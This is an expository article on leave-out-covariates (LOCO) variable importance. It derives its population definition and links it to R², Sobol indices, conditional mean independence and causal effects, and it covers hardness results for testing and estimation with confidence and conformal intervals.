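# Leave-out-covariates (LOCO) variable importance and testing conditional mean independence

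## What LOCO measures

Leave-out-covariates (LOCO) importance measures how much a set of input variables contributes to the prediction of an outcome. An analyst fits a prediction model with all the inputs, removes the inputs of interest, refits the model on the rest, and compares the two prediction errors. The rise in error is the importance of the removed inputs. The measure works with any prediction method, which makes it useful for random forests and neural networks, whose internal parameters, unlike linear regression coefficients, do not give one effect size per input.

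Suppose a clinic predicts its patients' blood pressure a year from now. It already records age, weight and current blood pressure, and is considering an expensive blood test. The decision depends on how much the test would improve predictions that already use those records. A test that mostly tracks age would improve them very little, even if it predicted blood pressure well by itself. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, recommend measuring importance by this added improvement when deciding what data to acquire. For a first screening of variables, or for finding a cheap substitute, they recommend measuring how well a variable predicts on its own, which can give a very different result.

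### The best prediction under squared error

Let Y be the outcome, X the covariates under examination (the blood test) and Z the remaining covariates (the clinic's records). "Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable; machine-learning researchers more often say "feature". A prediction function f turns the covariate values of a case into a single number, f(X,Z), and its expected squared error is

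E[(Y − f(X,Z))²],

where E denotes the average over the whole population of cases, not just over a sample.

The function with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean, μ(X,Z) = E[Y | X,Z]: the average outcome among cases that share the same covariate values. To see why, take all the cases with one particular combination of values. The function f has to give every one of them the same number, say c. The average of (Y − c)² over these cases equals the variance of their outcomes plus the squared distance between c and their average outcome. No choice of c changes the variance, and the squared distance disappears only when c is the average. Since this holds for every combination of values, it holds for the population. (Other ways of scoring errors have other best predictors. Under absolute error it is the conditional median.)

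Subtracting the best prediction from Y leaves the noise, ε = Y − μ(X,Z), which by construction has mean zero at every combination of X and Z.

If X is unavailable, the same reasoning makes μ(Z) = E[Y | Z] the best prediction. We refer to μ(X,Z) as the full regression and μ(Z) as the reduced regression. The reduced regression is the average of the full regression over the values of X that occur with a given Z, so μ(Z) = E[μ(X,Z) | Z]. It therefore uses whatever information Z contains about X, which would be lost by putting a blank or an average value in place of X in the full regression.

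### The definition and the rise in error

The LOCO importance ψ is the mean squared distance between the two regressions:

ψ = E[(μ(X,Z) − μ(Z))²].

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, use this notation and pair the definition with a second expression, the one from which LOCO takes its name:

ψ = E[(Y − μ(Z))²] − E[(Y − μ(X,Z))²].

Here ψ is the expected squared error without X minus the expected squared error with it. The two expressions look unlike each other, since the outcome does not even appear in the definition, but a few lines of algebra connect them. Write D for the gap μ(X,Z) − μ(Z). The error of the reduced regression then splits into noise and gap:

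Y − μ(Z) = [Y − μ(X,Z)] + [μ(X,Z) − μ(Z)] = ε + D.

Squaring both sides and averaging over the population gives

E[(Y − μ(Z))²] = E[ε²] + 2E[εD] + E[D²].

The term E[ε²] is the error of the full regression, and E[D²] is ψ. Only the cross term 2E[εD] stands in the way. But D depends on X and Z alone, so among cases that share the same X and Z it is a constant, and it can move outside the average:

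E[εD | X,Z] = D · E[ε | X,Z] = D · 0 = 0.

The cross term averages to zero at every combination of X and Z, so its overall average is also zero. Subtracting E[ε²] from both sides then gives a rise in error equal to ψ.

Because ψ is an average of squares, it cannot be negative. This means that, in the population, an extra covariate never makes the best prediction worse. ψ is zero exactly when the two regressions are equal, so one can test whether X matters by testing whether ψ is zero. The noise variance is part of both errors and cancels, so a noisier outcome does not change the value of ψ, though it does make ψ harder to estimate.

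These results do not automatically carry over to fitted models. The cross term vanished because ε averages to zero given X and Z. The residual of a fitted model, Y − μ̂(X,Z), averages to μ(X,Z) − μ̂(X,Z), which is zero only where the model is exactly right. For two fitted models, the difference in errors therefore need not equal the squared distance between their predictions, and it can be negative. The textbook chapter *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* notes that removing a feature sometimes improves performance.

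Yasenov and Adams-Cohen therefore distinguish three quantities. The first is the population importance ψ. The second, which we can call procedure-specific LOCO, is the increase in population-average error from the full model to the model without the covariate, when a learning procedure has fitted both to one training set. The third is the estimate of that increase from a finite evaluation sample. If both fitted models approach their conditional means as the training data grow, procedure-specific LOCO approaches ψ. Otherwise, the two can remain far apart. With a linear model, for example, procedure-specific LOCO may be close to zero for a covariate that acts only through its square, however large ψ is.

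### A worked example

Let X and Z be single standard normal covariates with correlation 0.9. Let Y = X + Z + ε, where the noise ε is independent of both and has variance 1.

The full regression is μ(X,Z) = X + Z, and its error is the noise variance, 1. For the reduced regression, the best guess of X given Z is 0.9Z, because both variables are standard normal with correlation 0.9. So μ(Z) = 0.9Z + Z = 1.9Z. The coefficient on Z has risen from 1 to 1.9, as Z takes over most of the work that X did. The gap between the regressions is the part of X that Z cannot supply:

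μ(X,Z) − μ(Z) = X − 0.9Z.

The variance of X − 0.9Z is 1 − 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.81 = 0.19, so ψ = 0.19. Comparing error variances gives the same answer. Without X, the prediction error is (X − 0.9Z) + ε, which has variance 1.19. With X, the error is ε, which has variance 1, and 1.19 − 1 = 0.19. For linear models in general, Verdinelli and Wasserman give the formula ψ = β² E[(X − E[X | Z])²], where β is the coefficient on X. Here β is 1 and the expectation is 0.19.

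If the correlation is 0 instead and the equation for Y is unchanged, Z carries no information about X. The reduced regression is then Z, the difference between the full and reduced regressions is X, and ψ = 1. The coefficient on X is 1 in both versions, but X's importance is more than five times as large in the uncorrelated one. The discussion of correlated covariates covers how to interpret this difference.

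| | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the full regression | 1 | 1 |
| Error of the reduced regression | 1.19 | 2 |
| ψ | 0.19 | 1 |
| Variance of Y | 4.8 | 3 |
| R², full regression | 0.792 | 0.667 |
| R², reduced regression | 0.752 | 0.333 |
| Fall in R² | 0.040 | 0.333 |

### R² and the Sobol index

The lower rows of the table put ψ on a more familiar scale. R² is the share of the outcome's variance that a prediction explains: one minus its expected squared error divided by Var(Y). Subtracting the reduced R² from the full R² leaves

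R²(full) − R²(reduced) = ψ / Var(Y).

In the correlated example, Var(Y) = 1 + 1 + 2(0.9) + 1 = 4.8, so removing X lowers R² by 0.19/4.8, or about 0.04. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, use this drop as the first example in their framework, which also covers measures of predictive performance for yes-or-no outcomes. The drop is the familiar change in R² from linear regression, but with the best possible predictors instead of linear ones.

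Dividing by Var(Y) removes the units. If the clinic measures blood pressure in millimetres of mercury, ψ is in squared millimetres of mercury, which few people can interpret, while a fall of 0.04 in R² means the same for any outcome. However, the division makes populations harder to compare, because Var(Y) may also differ between them. Between the two columns of the table, ψ differs by a factor of about 5, and the fall in R² differs by a factor of more than 8.

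Another form of ψ comes from sensitivity analysis, where engineers study how the inputs of a computer model drive the variance of its output. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, describe two indices named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The lower index of a set of inputs is the variance that those inputs explain by themselves. The upper index is the total variance minus whatever all the other inputs explain by themselves. With the full regression as the function under study, the upper index of X is

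E[Var(μ(X,Z) | Z)],

and this is ψ again. Hold Z fixed. The reduced regression μ(Z) is then the mean of μ(X,Z) over the values of X that go with this Z, so the mean squared gap between them is by definition the variance of μ(X,Z) given Z. Averaging over Z gives ψ.

This form is the average variance that remains in the full prediction once Z is known. In the example with correlation 0.9, X has variance 0.19 given Z, and because the variables are normal, this variance is the same at every value of Z. The full regression X + Z has variance 3.8. By the law of total variance, this is the sum of Var(1.9Z) = 3.61, which Z alone explains, and the remaining 0.19, which is ψ. By symmetry, X alone would also explain 3.61, nineteen times its LOCO importance.

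Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, collect these and several other expressions in one theorem and use it to argue that the usual division between variance-based and error-based measures is artificial. The argument is sound, but the theorem's first expression, E[Var(Y | Z)], should have the full regression μ(X,Z) in place of the outcome Y. As written, it includes the noise, and in the example it equals 1.19, the whole error of the reduced regression. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, prove that the corrected expression, E[Var(μ(X,Z) | Z)], equals LOCO.

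### One covariate or a group

The derivation also holds when X is a group of covariates, and Williamson and colleagues define importance for any such group. One name for the grouped version is "leave-one-group-out", mentioned in the paper on the R package *xplainfi* (2026). Grouping is often sensible. For example, a categorical variable such as region may occupy a dozen columns of a data set, and the importance of one column given the other eleven is rarely of interest.

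The importance of a group can differ from the sum of its members' importances. In the correlated example, X and Z each have ψ = 0.19. Without both, the best prediction is a constant, so the importance of the pair is the variance of the full regression, 3.8. This is ten times the sum because, when only one covariate is removed, the other still provides most of the same information.

Interactions have the opposite effect. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen consider an outcome equal to the product of two independent standard normal covariates plus noise. Neither covariate has any predictive value alone. If the model contains only these two, dropping either one removes the whole signal, which has variance 1, so each has ψ = 1. Dropping both removes the same signal, so the pair also has ψ = 1, half the sum of their individual values.

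### Where the idea came from

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017; preprint 2016, journal version 2018) introduced LOCO as "leave-one-covariate-out" in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*. Unlike ψ, their version used absolute errors. Its target was the mean or median rise in error when the covariate was left out, comparing two models fitted on one part of the data. The target therefore depended on the training data, which co-author Tibshirani listed as the ugly side of the method in the talk slides *LOCO* (2018). The slides also gave an algorithm-free target, ψ/Var(Y).

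Lei and colleagues called their approach similar in spirit to an older measure for random forests, which are prediction models that combine many decision trees. Breiman introduced that measure in *Random Forests* (2001), and it needs no second model. He shuffled one variable's values among the cases not used to train each tree, ran those cases through the trees again, and recorded how much the misclassification rate rose.

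### Population importance, model reliance and causal effect

*Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) distinguishes a variable's importance in the population from its importance within a given fitted model and from its causal importance. The quantity ψ measures importance in the population. It depends only on the joint distribution of X, Z and Y, so two analysts using different software are estimating the same number.

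How much a trained model relies on an input is a property of that model. In the earlier example with correlation 0.9, the crude predictors 1.9Z and 1.9X are equally accurate, each with an expected squared error of 1.19, but the first ignores X and the second uses only X. The importance ψ of X is 0.19 whichever predictor is used. Williamson and colleagues likewise warn that a feature of great predictive value can look unimportant simply because a particular algorithm makes little use of it.

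Breiman ran into the difference in a data set on diabetes. Shuffling variable 2 did the most damage to the forest's accuracy, and shuffling variable 8 came next. Yet a forest that used only variable 2 misclassified 29.7% of test cases, and adding variable 8 brought the figure down only to 29.4%. Adding variable 6, which had ranked third, brought it down to 26.4%. Breiman's explanation was that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2. The forest used variable 8 heavily, but anyone who already had variable 2 gained little from it. (LOCO would measure the gain over all the other variables and not over variable 2 alone, but overlap lowers it in the same way.)

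Neither ψ nor the behaviour of a trained model establishes a causal effect, which is how the outcome would change if somebody changed X. Nicotine stains on the fingers help to predict lung disease when the data contain no record of smoking, so their ψ is positive, but cleaning the fingers would not prevent the disease. Conversely, if smoking caused lung disease only through tar deposits, and Z included an exact measurement of the tar, smoking would add nothing to the prediction and its ψ would be zero.

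## Zero LOCO importance and conditional mean independence

The importance ψ is zero exactly when

E[Y | X,Z] = E[Y | Z] almost surely.

This condition is called conditional mean independence, which means that among cases with the same Z, the average outcome does not vary with X. For the clinic, it would mean that patients of the same age, weight and current blood pressure have the same average blood pressure a year later, whatever their result on the expensive test.

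### The proof

Let D again be the gap μ(X,Z) − μ(Z), so that ψ = E[D²]. If D is zero with probability one, then so is D², and its average ψ is zero.

For the converse, suppose that ψ = 0 and choose any number t > 0. Since D² is never negative, its average is at least t times the probability that it exceeds t:

E[D²] ≥ t · P(D² > t).

The left side is zero, so P(D² > t) = 0 for t = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If D is nonzero, D² is larger than at least one of these numbers. A countable union of events with probability zero has probability zero, so D = 0 with probability one.

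"Almost surely" means with probability one, so the two regressions may still differ at combinations of X and Z that never occur in the population. If every patient at the clinic is over 40, ψ = 0 does not rule out that the test would help predict blood pressure in younger people.

Rejecting the hypothesis ψ = 0 therefore supports the conclusion that X can improve the squared-error prediction of Y for someone who already knows Z. Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, count this interpretation among the attractions of the hypothesis. The conclusion concerns the best predictors, not a particular model. A rejection does not show that the improvement is large, because with enough patients a test can detect a ψ much too small to justify the price of the blood test. If the test does not reject, ψ may be zero,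 or the sample may be too small for the test to detect a nonzero ψ.

Lee and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Conditional Mean Independence*, use the equivalent hypothesis that the error of the reduced regression, Y − μ(Z), averages to zero given X and Z. This error always averages to zero given Z alone, so under the hypothesis X does not help predict where the reduced regression will be too high or too low.

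### Conditional independence is a stronger condition

Conditional independence requires the whole distribution of Y given X and Z to equal the distribution of Y given Z alone. Equal distributions have equal means, so conditional independence implies conditional mean independence. The reverse is false. Let

Y = Xε,

where ε is standard normal noise, independent of X and Z. Then μ(X,Z) = X · E[ε] = 0, and μ(Z) = 0 as well, so ψ = 0. But the variance of Y given X and Z is X². If X is either 1 or 3, about 95% of outcomes fall within 2 units of zero in the first case and within 6 units in the second. Someone who wants a single best guess under squared error gains nothing from X, but someone who wants a range that will contain the outcome needs it. A blood test that picked out patients with erratic blood pressure, without revealing whether the pressure would go up or down, would have zero LOCO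 importance and could still be medically useful.

*Test and Measure for Partial Mean Dependence Based on Machine Learning Methods* (Cai, Guo and Zhong, 2022) points out that conditional independence is the same as conditional mean independence of the indicator I(Y ≤ y) for every number y, where I(Y ≤ y) is 1 if the outcome is at most y and 0 otherwise. This is because the mean of the indicator is the probability that Y is at most y, and these probabilities for all y determine the distribution. In the example, the probability that Y is at most 1 is 0.84 when X = 1 and 0.63 when X = 3, so conditional mean independence of the indicator fails at y = 1, although it holds at y = 0, where both probabilities are one half.

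For a binary outcome coded 0 or 1, conditional mean independence and conditional independence are equivalent, because the mean is the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution. They can differ when the outcome has a third possible value. For example, an outcome that is always 1 has the same mean as one that is 0 or 2 with equal probability, but a different distribution.

A valid test of conditional mean independence is also a valid test of conditional independence. A test is valid at the 5% level if it rejects with probability at most 5% under every distribution in the null hypothesis. Every distribution that satisfies conditional independence also satisfies conditional mean independence, so the 5% bound holds for both hypotheses, and the analyst may reject both if the test rejects.

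A test of conditional independence cannot be used to test conditional mean independence. When Y = Xε, a valid test of conditional independence may reject nearly always. That rejection would be correct, but an analyst who took it as evidence that X improves squared-error prediction would be wrong. A test of the mean condition can be used for both purposes, but it can lack power as a test of conditional independence. When X affects only the spread of Y, a valid mean test at the 5% level rejects no more than 5% of the time, however large the sample. Lee and Zhang consider the mean condition more targeted for regression and note that statisticians have given it much less attention than conditional independence.

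### How the measure of error changes the hypothesis

For any measure of prediction error, the LOCO importance of X is the lowest expected error achievable without X minus the lowest achievable with it. Dai, Shen and Pan (2021), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, show that this difference is zero under every measure if the response is independent of X given the other covariates. The other conditions that make it zero depend on the measure. In the extreme case, a measure gives every prediction the same penalty, and every covariate has zero importance.

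Under absolute error, where the conditional median is the best prediction, X has zero importance when some function of Z alone is a conditional median of Y given X and Z. This can happen even when the conditional means differ. Suppose an insurer's customers each claim either nothing or 1,000 dollars in a year. Half of them have X = 0 and a 5% chance of claiming, and the other half have X = 1 and a 10% chance. The median claim is zero in both groups, so X has no importance under absolute error, and an insurer that set its premiums by this result would charge both groups the same. But the mean claims are 50 and 100 dollars, against 75 without X, so ψ = 25² = 625.

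The medians can also differ when the means do not. For example, the noise in Y = Xε could be an exponential variable minus its mean instead of a normal variable. This noise is skewed, with mean zero and median −0.31. Then ψ is still zero, but the median of Y is −0.31 when X = 1 and −0.92 when X = 3, so using X to predict Y reduces the absolute error.

Classification accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct. As Williamson and colleagues note, the most accurate classifier predicts 1 when the conditional probability of a 1 is above one half, and 0 otherwise. Suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, P(Y = 1) is 0.6 when X = 0 and 0.9 when X = 1, and there are no other covariates. With X, the best classifier predicts 1 in both groups and is correct in (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 75% of cases. Without X, the overall probability of a 1 is 0.75, so the best classifier still always predicts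 1 and is correct in 75% of cases, and the importance of X for accuracy is therefore zero.

Under squared error, the full predictions are 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in the other, and the reduced prediction is 0.75 in both. The full and reduced predictions differ by 0.15 in each group, so ψ = 0.15² = 0.0225. Suppose Y = 1 means that a patient recovers. X then separates patients with a 40% risk of not recovering from patients with a 10% risk, but it does not improve accuracy because both risks are below one half. If the first probability had been 0.4 instead of 0.6, X would have changed the prediction for half the patients and raised the accuracy from 65% to 75%.

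Williamson and colleagues also treat two other measures for binary outcomes. Deviance scores a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the observed outcome, and they scale it so that a prediction that ignores all covariates scores zero. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen case with Y = 1 receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen case with Y = 0. Ties count as half below. The conditional mean is the best predictor for both measures.

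| Measure, in the example with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 | Without X | With X | Importance of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 0.1875 | 0.165 | 0.0225 |
| Classification accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Deviance | 0 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The values in the last column are on different scales, so their sizes are not comparable, but whether they are zero is. For a binary outcome, zero importance under deviance or AUC is equivalent to conditional mean independence, as it is under squared error. Any loss of information about the conditional probability lowers the deviance score, and a prediction achieves the best AUC only if it ranks cases in the order of their conditional probabilities. Zero importance under accuracy does not imply conditional mean independence, because accuracy depends only on whether the conditional probability is above or below one half.

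For an outcome with many possible values, an analyst who wants to test conditional independence has to score a predicted distribution, not just a predicted number. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) proves that the importance is then zero if and only if conditional independence holds, provided that the scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that only the true distribution achieves the best expected score. The logarithmic score is an example. Under this score, when Y = Xε, a forecaster would score better by widening the predicted distribution when X was large. The result also requires a model class rich enough to contain the true distribution, because otherwise X may matter in a way that no model in the class can express.

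### When X is a treatment

Under further assumptions, a test of ψ = 0 is also a test for a causal effect. Suppose that X is 1 for patients who take a drug and 0 for those who do not. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, of which the clinic observes only one. The causal reading needs three assumptions:

- Z contains every confounder, so that among patients with the same Z, who takes the drug is unrelated to the potential outcomes. This assumption is called exchangeability.
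- The observed outcome is Y(1) for patients who took the drug and Y(0) for those who did not. This is consistency.
- At every value of Z, some patients take the drug and some do not. This is positivity.

The covariates in Z must also predate the treatment, or they could hide its effect, as the tar measurement hid the effect of smoking.

With these assumptions, μ(1,Z) is the average outcome that patients with a given Z would have if they all took the drug, and μ(0,Z) is the average if none did. Call the difference δ(Z), the average effect of the drug at that Z, and let p(Z) be the share of patients who take it. The full regression is μ(0,Z) + Xδ(Z), and the reduced one is μ(0,Z) + p(Z)δ(Z). The gap is therefore (X − p(Z))δ(Z). Squaring and averaging it gives

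ψ = E[p(Z)(1 − p(Z)) δ(Z)²].

By positivity, p(Z)(1 − p(Z)) is never zero, so ψ = 0 exactly when δ(Z) = 0 almost surely. Rejecting ψ = 0 therefore means that the drug has a nonzero average effect in some subgroup defined by Z. Lundborg and colleagues give the same interpretation, but their inequality covers only subgroups in which treatment raises the outcome. Read literally, it excludes a treatment that lowers the outcome for everyone, even though such a treatment also violates conditional mean independence.

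A subgroup effect can exist without an overall effect. Suppose a coin toss decides who takes a drug that lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg in half of the patients and raises it by 10 in the other half, and Z records which half a patient belongs to. The average effect is zero, but ψ = 0.25 × 100 = 25. A drug that lowered everyone's pressure by 10 would have the same ψ, so ψ does not show whether a treatment helps or harms. ψ also depends on the proportion of patients treated, even when the drug's effects stay the same. If only one patient in ten took the drug, ψ would fall to 0.09 × 100 = 9.

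Randomising the treatment ensures exchangeability. In observational data, exchangeability is an assumption about unmeasured variables, and no test of ψ can check it. If a confounder is missing from Z, ψ may be positive for a drug that does nothing. Even when all three assumptions hold and ψ = 0, the drug may still affect outcomes, for example by making them more variable without changing their averages.

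Williamson and colleagues describe a different causal use of the same framework, which is to measure how much a patient characteristic helps in choosing treatments. The function they evaluate is a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient, and its score is the average outcome if everybody followed it. Even a characteristic that predicts the outcome very well has no importance on this measure if the same treatment is best at all of its values.

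### Why no test works for every distribution

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no useful test of ψ = 0 exists for continuous data if the only assumption is that the observations are independent. Their theorem concerns conditional independence when X, Y and Z have a joint density. If a test's size, meaning its highest probability of rejecting under any such null distribution, is at most 5%, then its power is at most 5% against every alternative, at every sample size. The test is therefore no more powerful than rejecting at random 5% of the time. This remains true when the data are restricted to a bounded range.

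The theorem also applies to tests of ψ = 0. A test that is valid for every conditionally mean independent distribution is also valid for every conditionally independent one. Its power is therefore at most 5% at every distribution with ψ > 0, since each of these is an alternative to conditional independence.

The proof encodes X in the digits of Z. Suppose a test has power above 5% against some distribution in which X matters. The proof cuts off each value of Z after, say, its tenth decimal place and appends the first few digits of X. If Z begins 0.4172916305 and X begins 0.83, the new Z is 0.417291630583. It differs from the old Z by less than one part in a billion, but its last digits contain the shortened X. Given the new Z, the shortened X therefore adds no information about Y, so the altered distribution belongs to the null hypothesis.

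The altered data are almost identical to the original data, so the test rejects almost as often as before, which is still more than 5% of the time. But the null hypothesis is true for the altered data, so the test is not valid. Shah and Peters do this with binary digits and add a little noise so that the new distribution has a density. Because a test could be built to look for information in the late digits, they consider many ways of hiding X and show that any given test must miss at least one.

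In LOCO, the new reduced regression changes sharply with the last digits of Z, and no regression method could learn such a function from a realistic sample. X therefore appears to improve the prediction, although Z already contains the same information in an unusable form.

Testing ordinary independence, with no Z, does not have this problem. An analyst can shuffle the values of X among the cases many times and compare the observed association with the shuffled ones, which controls the type I error exactly. To adjust for Z, the analyst would have to shuffle X only among cases with the same Z, and when Z is continuous no two cases share a value. If Z takes only a few values, the analyst can test conditional independence by running an ordinary independence test within each group of cases with the same Z. Shah and Peters note that the impossibility comes from the continuity of Z and remains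 when X and Y are discrete.

Their theorem requires a test to control its type I error over all null distributions together. Many familiar tests meet only a weaker standard, pointwise asymptotic level, which means that for each null distribution separately the type I error approaches 5% or less as the sample grows, with no limit on how large a sample that takes. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that testing for a zero mean is also impossible under the stricter standard if all distributions with finite variance are allowed, as Sutherland (2026) recounts in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*. Yet the t-test for a zero mean has pointwise asymptotic level, and its power approaches one against any fixed nonzero mean.

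Sutherland proved that conditional independence cannot be tested in the same way. For any test with pointwise level, there are alternatives against which its limiting power is arbitrarily close to the level. The situation is still better than under the stricter standard, since Sutherland also constructed a test with pointwise level whose limiting power exceeds the level against every alternative. The negative result does not automatically extend to ψ, because the alternatives against which a test has low power might be ones like Y = Xε, where ψ is zero and conditional mean independence holds.

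### What a usable test has to assume

A test must exclude some null distributions to have any power. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists the usual ways to do this: assuming a parametric model, knowing or accurately estimating the distribution of X given Z, restricting the shape of the relationships, or requiring the distributions of X and Y to change smoothly with Z. For tests of ψ = 0 based on machine learning, Lundborg and colleagues recommend restricting the null hypothesis to distributions for which the analyst's regression methods estimate the necessary conditional means well. This rules out the hidden-digit distributions, whose reduced regressions nobody could estimate.

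Shah and Peters' residual-based test regresses Y on Z and X on Z, and it requires the product of the two mean squared estimation errors to be small compared with 1/n, where n is the sample size. These errors measure distance from the true conditional means, so they exclude noise. If X and Y each have variance of about 1 and there are 10,000 observations, two errors of 0.001 would give a product of one millionth, which is a hundredth of 1/n. Flexible methods can often reach this accuracy when Z has few dimensions or the regressions are simple. Cai and colleagues likewise assume that the estimation errors shrink at a certain rate as the training set grows.

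Lee and Zhang need to estimate only the reduced regression, and assume that a sum of simple functions of Z can approximate it. Their theory also assumes that the noise is independent of the covariates. Under the null hypothesis, this makes Y independent of X given Z, so the theory does not guarantee type I error control in cases like Y = Xε, where X affects only the spread of Y.

A poor regression can make LOCO importance appear positive when it is zero. Let Z be standard normal, and let Y and X each equal Z² plus their own independent noise of variance 1. Once Z is known, X does not improve the prediction of Y, so ψ = 0. But Z is useless by itself in a linear model, because Z and Z² are uncorrelated, and the reduced model has an expected squared error of 3. Adding X lowers the error to 1.67 because X is correlated with Z². The apparent importance of 1.33 arises only because the reduced model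 is linear, and more data would make the false result more certain. A model flexible enough to learn Z² would remove this false importance.

Failures of this kind seem to matter more in practice than hidden digits. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) examines a popular kernel-based test, which in effect regresses many functions of the variables on Z, and traces its difficulties to errors in these regressions. Given the true regressions, a version of the test controls type I error at every sample size. The assumption to worry about is therefore that the regressions are accurate.

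Shah and Peters prefer to put the assumption in this form partly because an analyst can compare several regression methods on fresh data and keep the one with the smallest prediction error. But the analyst still cannot confirm that the best method is good enough, because its prediction error is the sum of the noise variance and the estimation error, and the analyst does not know how much of the total is noise.

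## Estimating LOCO from data

An analyst first has to choose between estimating procedure-specific LOCO, which compares two fitted models, and the population importance ψ, which compares the best possible predictions. A clinic that has already chosen its software needs procedure-specific LOCO to judge whether the blood test is worth its price, while a researcher needs ψ to learn whether the test carries extra information about future blood pressure, regardless of the software.

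The calculations are almost the same, but the intervals are for different quantities. Lei and colleagues construct an interval for procedure-specific LOCO that works with any learning method, however poor. Williamson and colleagues construct an interval for ψ, but it requires both fitted models to approach their conditional means quickly enough.

In its simplest form, the procedure has seven steps:

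1. Choose the covariates X to remove and the measure of prediction error.
2. Divide the cases at random into a training part and a test part.
3. Fit the full model to the training part, using X and Z.
4. Fit the reduced model to the same training part, using only Z and repeating the whole learning procedure, including any tuning.
5. For each test case, subtract the error of the full model from the error of the reduced model.
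6. Average these differences.
7. Use their spread to attach an interval to the average.

The training cases cannot also serve as test cases, because a flexible model can fit its training data closely without predicting new cases well. Even in least-squares regression, adding a covariate never worsens the fit to the training data, including when the covariate is a column of random numbers.

Both models should be tested on the same cases. In the earlier example with correlation 0.9, the difference between the two models' squared errors on a single case has a standard deviation of 0.91. If each model had its own test cases, the standard deviation would be 2.20, because the noise in the two errors would no longer cancel.

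### Intervals for a fitted procedure

Lei and colleagues use half of the data for fitting and half for testing. They define the rise in error for a new case as

Δ = |Y − μ̂(Z)| − |Y − μ̂(X,Z)|,

where μ̂(Z) and μ̂(X,Z) are the two fitted models. If a patient's blood pressure turns out to be 140, and the full model predicted 136 and the reduced model 131, then Δ = 9 − 4 = 5.

The models do not change after the training stage, so the values of Δ in the m test cases are independent draws from one distribution. An ordinary 95% interval for the mean of that distribution is

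Δ̄ ± 1.96 s/√m,

where Δ̄ is the average of the m values and s is their standard deviation. The interval requires Δ to have a finite variance and m to be large enough for the normal approximation. The number of covariates does not affect the approximation, since Δ is a single number whether the model has six inputs or six thousand. The same formula works for squared errors.

Lei and colleagues also suggest the median of Δ, which a few extreme errors cannot distort. The mean and the median can lead to different conclusions. For example, a blood test that detects a rare condition might greatly improve the prediction for one patient in fifty and barely change the others. The mean of Δ could then be large and the median close to zero.

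The sign test for the median counts the test cases with a positive Δ. If the median is zero, each case has an even chance of being positive, so the count behaves like the number of heads in m coin tosses. With 100 test cases, 60 or more positive values would occur with probability 0.028. The test is valid at any sample size and assumes only that Δ has a continuous distribution. This assumption fails if removing the covariate leaves some predictions unchanged, because Δ is then zero for those cases.

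The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences. It ranks the differences by absolute value and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. This usually gives it more power than the sign test, but it requires the distribution of Δ to be symmetric as well as continuous.

Symmetry is doubtful for squared errors, as an example in *xplainfi* illustrates. The example has 5,000 simulated cases with Y = 2X₁ + X₃ plus a little noise. X₂ has correlation 0.8 with X₁ but no effect of its own, and X₄ is irrelevant. The population importance ψ of X₁ is 4 × (1 − 0.64) = 1.44. For a random forest, the package reports an importance of 0.75 for X₁ and a Wilcoxon interval from 1.05 to 1.29, which contains neither the estimate nor ψ.

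This is probably because the differences are skewed. If both regressions were exact and the noise were negligible, each difference would equal D², the squared gap between the regressions, which has mean 1.44 and median 0.66. The Wilcoxon interval is for the pseudomedian, the median of the average of two randomly chosen differences, which would be 1.00. The mean, median and pseudomedian would be equal if the distribution were symmetric. Since they differ here, the normal interval is the appropriate one for the mean rise in squared error.

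### The lasso example

Lei and colleagues tried the procedure on 200 simulated observations with 500 independent covariates, of which only five affected the outcome. They used the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They fitted it to the first half of the data, choosing the penalty by cross-validation, and it selected all five relevant covariates and 12 irrelevant ones.

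They then removed each of the 17 in turn, refitted the lasso with the same cross-validation, and used the second half of the data to compute Wilcoxon intervals for the median rise in error. Each interval had level 1 − 0.1/17, or about 99.4%, so that all 17 would be correct with probability at least 90%. The intervals for the five relevant covariates were well above zero, and the other 12 were close to zero. Selecting the 17 covariates did not bias the intervals, because the selection did not use the second half.

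Tibshirani repeated the exercise on similar data with several learning methods. A sparse additive model, which adds up a flexible curve for each covariate it includes, selected the five relevant covariates and only three others. But only three of the 20 covariates that Tibshirani examined for a random forest were relevant. Both methods used the same data, so the disagreement comes from the procedures.

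### Local intervals from conformal prediction

A covariate may matter at some of its values and not at others. To study this, Lei and colleagues use conformal prediction, which builds intervals that contain a new outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The analyst fits a model on one half of the data, computes its absolute errors on the other half, and sets q to roughly the 90th percentile of those errors. The interval for a new case is the model's prediction plus or minus q. Since the new case comes from the same population as the held-out cases, its error exceeds q at most about 10% of the time, even if the model is wrong.

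The analyst then calculates Δ for every outcome in this interval. Suppose the full model predicts 136, the reduced model predicts 126 and q is 4, so the interval runs from 132 to 140. An outcome of 132 would give Δ = 6 − 4 = 2, and an outcome of 136 or more would give Δ = 10. The local interval for Δ is therefore 2 to 10. With q = 8, it would be −6 to 10. In general, the local interval is entirely above zero only if the two predictions differ by more than 2q.

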